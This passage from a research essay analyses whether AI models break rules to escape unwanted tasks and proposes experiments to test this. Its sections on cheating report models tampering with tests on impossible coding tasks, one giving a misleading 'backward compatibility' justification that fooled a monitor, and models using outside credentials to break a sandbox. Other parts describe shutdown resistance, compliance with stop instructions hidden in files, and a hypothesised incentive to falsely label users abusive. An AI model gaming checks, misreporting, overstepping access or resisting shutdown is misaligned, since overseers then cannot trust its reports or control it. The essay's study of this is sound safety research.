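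The answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Some models favoured whichever option came first, and a model often left different conversations under different methods. The inserted question also mentioned feeling "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable", which may have suggested an answer. This sensitivity makes a single rate of leaving hard to interpret, but it does not prove that the models have no preferences. Ensign and colleagues point out that people's preferences also shift with the wording of a question.

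A model's explanation of its choice is little help in determining why it made that choice. After a user correctly pointed out an error, Qwen chose to leave the conversation and wrote that leaving would stop the user from relying on wrong information. In one such case it added that it did not want to talk to other users either, but it did not say this consistently when the researchers repeated the question. Language models learn from text written by people, who often leave unpleasant conversations and explain why, so a model could produce both the exit and the explanation without feeling anything.

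A perverse incentive can arise without distress, however, as the simulated robot shows. The incentive depends on how much a model will give up to get out of a task, and Ensign and colleagues let models leave without giving anything up. An experimenter could make a model that leaves lose a task it usually prefers, then increase the loss until the model stays. That would give a rough value for b, the benefit of release in the formal model.

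According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the two models can end conversations in the company's consumer chat products when a user is persistently harmful or abusive. The model must first try several times to redirect the conversation, unless the user asks it to end the chat. It is not supposed to leave when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new chat immediately.

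Anthropic introduced the feature because of tests before Opus 4's release. The model strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed a pattern of "apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations. The announcement doesn't include how often this happened, and Anthropic says it remains highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status. The simulations suggest that Opus 4 would leave an abusive conversation if allowed to, but they are not evidence that it would break a rule to do so.

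### Choosing between tasks

Newer tests compare tasks directly. *Task Preferences*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 artificial tasks. The best predictors of a model's choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult the task was. Mythos Preview's choices had a higher correlation with difficulty than any other tested model's. It was also the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that required more independent exploration.

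Mythos Preview seems to have favoured hard tasks, which we would not expect if effort were generally a burden for it. But a choice between two tasks can't show whether the model would rather do neither. A pupil who prefers history to maths may still want to skip both. Adding an option to do nothing would bring the test closer to the definition of a burden.

It is unclear how far this result extends to later models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare assessment of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, but was commenting on the assessment as a whole rather than on this result in particular.

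### Cheating on impossible tasks

Evidence for the second link, in which an act removes the task, comes mainly from programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues made repairs to real software projects impossible by changing one expected answer in the tests, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 cheated on 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. On short, self-contained problems with one changed answer, GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

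Agents that cheated sometimes gave false or misleading accounts of their work. In one case, the task was to make a program stop using outdated settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer them. Opus 4.1 wrote a program that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", meaning that older software would still work. A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation.

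The two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the repairs to larger projects. These rates are estimates of p, the chance of detection in the formal model. The researchers ran the monitors on saved records, so the agents faced no penalty for being caught, and the experiment did not test whether one would have deterred them.

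Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero. It also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, where seeing the tests had helped them do honest work.

Anthropic has reported that its latest models break rules much less often on a related test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by going outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The 2025 rates are therefore a poor guide to current models.

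Part of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The sandbox test is also weaker evidence than the programming test about relief from unwanted tasks, because a model that breaks out of the sandbox can then complete its task, so it may be breaking the rule in order to do the work.

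### Wanting to pass or wanting to stop

The same problem affects the programming results. Developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass tests. A model trained this way may cheat because training rewarded passing, rather than to save effort. Zhong and colleagues describe the behaviour as treating a pass as the way to get more reward.

Two of Zhong and colleagues' results fit this explanation better than they fit relief. The first is that agents cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. If they cheated to avoid effort, we might expect the opposite. This result is not decisive, because the researchers counted only successful cheating, and an agent may have to understand a complicated project before it can cheat successfully. Agents may have tried just as often on the harder tasks and failed.

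The second result concerns the loop of failed attempts and reports, the part of the task an agent would have most reason to escape. Agents cheated on 38% of tasks on average when they could submit repeatedly and on 33% when they had only one submission, so most of the cheating occurred even without the loop. The five-percentage-point difference may not come from a wish to end the loop either, since more submissions also give agents more chances to cheat successfully.

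A finding about a model's internal activity points slightly the other way. According to *Model Welfare*, a companion page to the summary of Anthropic's report, representations of negative emotion preceded cheating in Mythos Preview. Researchers detect these representations with probes, simple statistical tools that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it is representing a concept such as fear. If failing at a task produced something like frustration, and cheating relieved it, we would expect this order. But repeated failure could also produce both the negative representations and the cheating, without either causing the other. A model can also represent an emotion without having it, as it must when it writes about an unhappy character.

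To tell the two motives apart, an experimenter would have to make the pass and the end of the work occur separately. The agent would learn the rules in advance, and the task would be equally long in every version. The table gives the results we would expect from two simple kinds of model.

| What cheating brings | A model that wants the pass | A model that wants to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A pass and the end of the work | Cheats often | Cheats often |
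| A pass, followed by another task of the same length | Cheats often | Cheats rarely |
| The end of the work, scored as a failure | Cheats rarely | Cheats often |
| Neither | Cheats rarely | Cheats rarely |

The first row is the ordinary programming test, in which both kinds of model behave alike. The last row would show how much of the cheating is habit, because a model might keep tampering with tests even when it gains nothing.

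Explaining the rules could change the results. GPT-5's cheating was very sensitive to the wording of its instructions, so a small difference in tone between versions could hide the effect of relief. The versions would have to be worded as similarly as possible, and the model would have to believe them.

### What a permitted exit changed

GPT-5 and o3 cheated less when Zhong and colleagues let them flag a task for human help, but it is unclear whether this was because they could end the run or because they had been told what to do with a faulty task.

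If GPT-5 had been trying to avoid work in general, it could have used the flag as freely as Allan used his break card, even on ordinary tasks with nothing wrong with them, and its score on those tasks would have fallen sharply. Zhong and colleagues describe the loss of performance as relatively small, so the models seem not to have used the flag mainly to avoid work they could do.

This does not rule out a narrower aversion to tasks that cannot be finished. A model could work willingly on a solvable problem and still favour anything that ends an impossible one. To test this, an experimenter could give one group the original flag, which ends the run, and another group a flag that reports the fault without ending the run. Both flags should reduce cheating equally if only reporting matters, but the original should reduce it more if ending the run matters too.

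Claude Opus 4.1 would be worth testing this way because the flag affected it much less. It may not have recognised the faults, or it may have prioritised passing over both reporting and stopping.

### Exits that open only after misconduct

A model can use Anthropic's feature for ending conversations only after persistent abuse or harmful requests, or when the user asks. If a model had another reason to end a conversation, this rule would give it an incentive to describe an ordinary user as abusive, or to provoke the user into abuse. This incentive is inferred from the rule. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Ensign and colleagues' experiments test whether any model acts on it.

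Several features of Anthropic's rule weaken the incentive. The model has to try repeatedly to redirect the conversation before ending a chat, which takes longer than completing many ordinary requests. Anyone who reads the conversation can check a false claim of abuse. The model could also leave in a less harmful way, by suggesting that the user ask it to end the chat. Provoking the user would be harder to detect than a false claim, because the abuse would be real and the model's part in it might look like clumsiness.

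The incentive could also arise in training even if the model has no wish to leave. Suppose a developer scores each reply, and replies to hostile users tend to score below zero. If the model scores zero after ending a conversation, it will get a better total by ending hostile conversations early, just as the simulated robot did by entering the forbidden zone. Training could then favour whatever makes an ending permissible, including remarks that provoke a difficult user into abuse. The developer could prevent this by giving the ending its own score, or by leaving the rest of the conversation out of the comparison.

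A model would have a more direct incentive to misbehave if its own misconduct triggered an exit. Ensign and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Bing Chat could end a conversation when an automatic classifier fired, probably to avoid controversial output. If a classifier ends conversations because of what the model wrote, a model could get out of an unwanted one by writing something banned. This would be release by the sanction, and a more sensitive classifier would make it easier. Nothing suggests that Bing's model did this.

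The closest evidence on false reports comes from the flag for human help. This flag was also meant for a specific condition, a faulty task, and a model that wanted to stop could have reported a fault that did not exist. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, which suggests that the models rarely did this. But programming is not what models most often choose to leave, so the result may not apply to hostile conversations.

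An experimenter could test for this incentive with simulated users who are demanding but polite. One group of models could end a conversation at any time, while the other could do so only after abuse. Independent readers would rate the conversations without knowing which rule applied. If the second group called polite messages abusive more often, or wrote insulting replies more often, the restriction on ending conversations would be the likely cause.

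Letting a model leave for any reason would remove the perverse incentive, but users would lose conversations that should continue. Ensign and colleagues found that models left because a user had correctly pointed out their mistake or was upset about writer's block. They suggest milder options, such as letting a model decline to answer until the subject changes. The chat service Auren lets its model block a user for a limited time, with longer blocks for repeated or serious abuse.

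### Stopping when told to

Some models have instead resisted shutdown to finish their tasks. This is evidence against a general wish to stop, at least in those models and tasks, because a model that found the work a burden should welcome being told to stop.

Compliance with a request to stop is harder to interpret, because a model would comply whether it wanted to stop or simply followed instructions. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models by inserting requests to stop into recorded programming sessions. When the models could check that a request was genuine, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

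Less expectedly, some models stopped when the request to stop had no authority. Biyani and colleagues hid a stop instruction in files and data that the models read while working. The correct response was to carry on. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, xAI's Grok 4.6 in 15, Anthropic's Fable 5 in one, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none.

A model might accept a doubtful message because it offers a way out of an unwanted task, as a worker looking for an excuse to go home might. Obedience is the simpler explanation for Gemini and Grok, though, because the hidden message claimed to come from a human overseer and they had no way of checking it. Researchers could test whether relief is a motive by hiding the same message in tasks that a model usually prefers and in tasks that it usually avoids. A model that merely obeys should stop about equally often in both.

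### Breaking a rule to be taken off a task

None of these studies tests whether a model will break a rule because being caught ends its task. An experiment could test this by varying what happens after the model is caught.

The experimenter would first need a task that the model is willing to give up something to avoid. Otherwise, a model might keep the rule only because it didn't mind the task. Apart from removing the task, the forbidden act should bring no benefit and do no real damage. For example, the act could be opening a file that is marked as private but contains nothing useful. Tampering with a test would be unsuitable because it might also earn the model a pass.

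The model would then work under one of four sets of rules, with a detection chance of either 20% or 80% and the task either ending or continuing after detection. Detection would bring the same reprimand in every case. If detection ends the task, a model that gains more from release than it loses from the reprimand should open the file more often when detection is more likely. If the task continues, a higher chance of detection should make the model open the file less often or make no difference.

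This reversal would be hard to explain in other ways. Curiosity or carelessness might lead a model to open the file, but neither would explain why it does so more often when detection is likely. Repeating the experiment with a task the model prefers would be a further check, because the reversal should then disappear.

A final version of the experiment would add a permitted exit that works immediately and carries no penalty. If the model broke the rule only to escape the task, the violations should stop. The experimenter could then make the exit slower or less reliable and see when the violations returned, which would show how fast and reliable an exit must be to prevent them for that model and task.

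The result would apply only to a model that had been told the rules. A model can also learn through training, without being told, that a violation can end the work. Testing for that would require training a model on tasks where violations sometimes had this effect. A model that recognises a test may also behave unusually well. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges had more difficulty recognising tests as tests when they were built from real developers' conversations than when they were built from standard benchmarks, so recorded sessions of real work would be a better setting for the experiment than an invented office.
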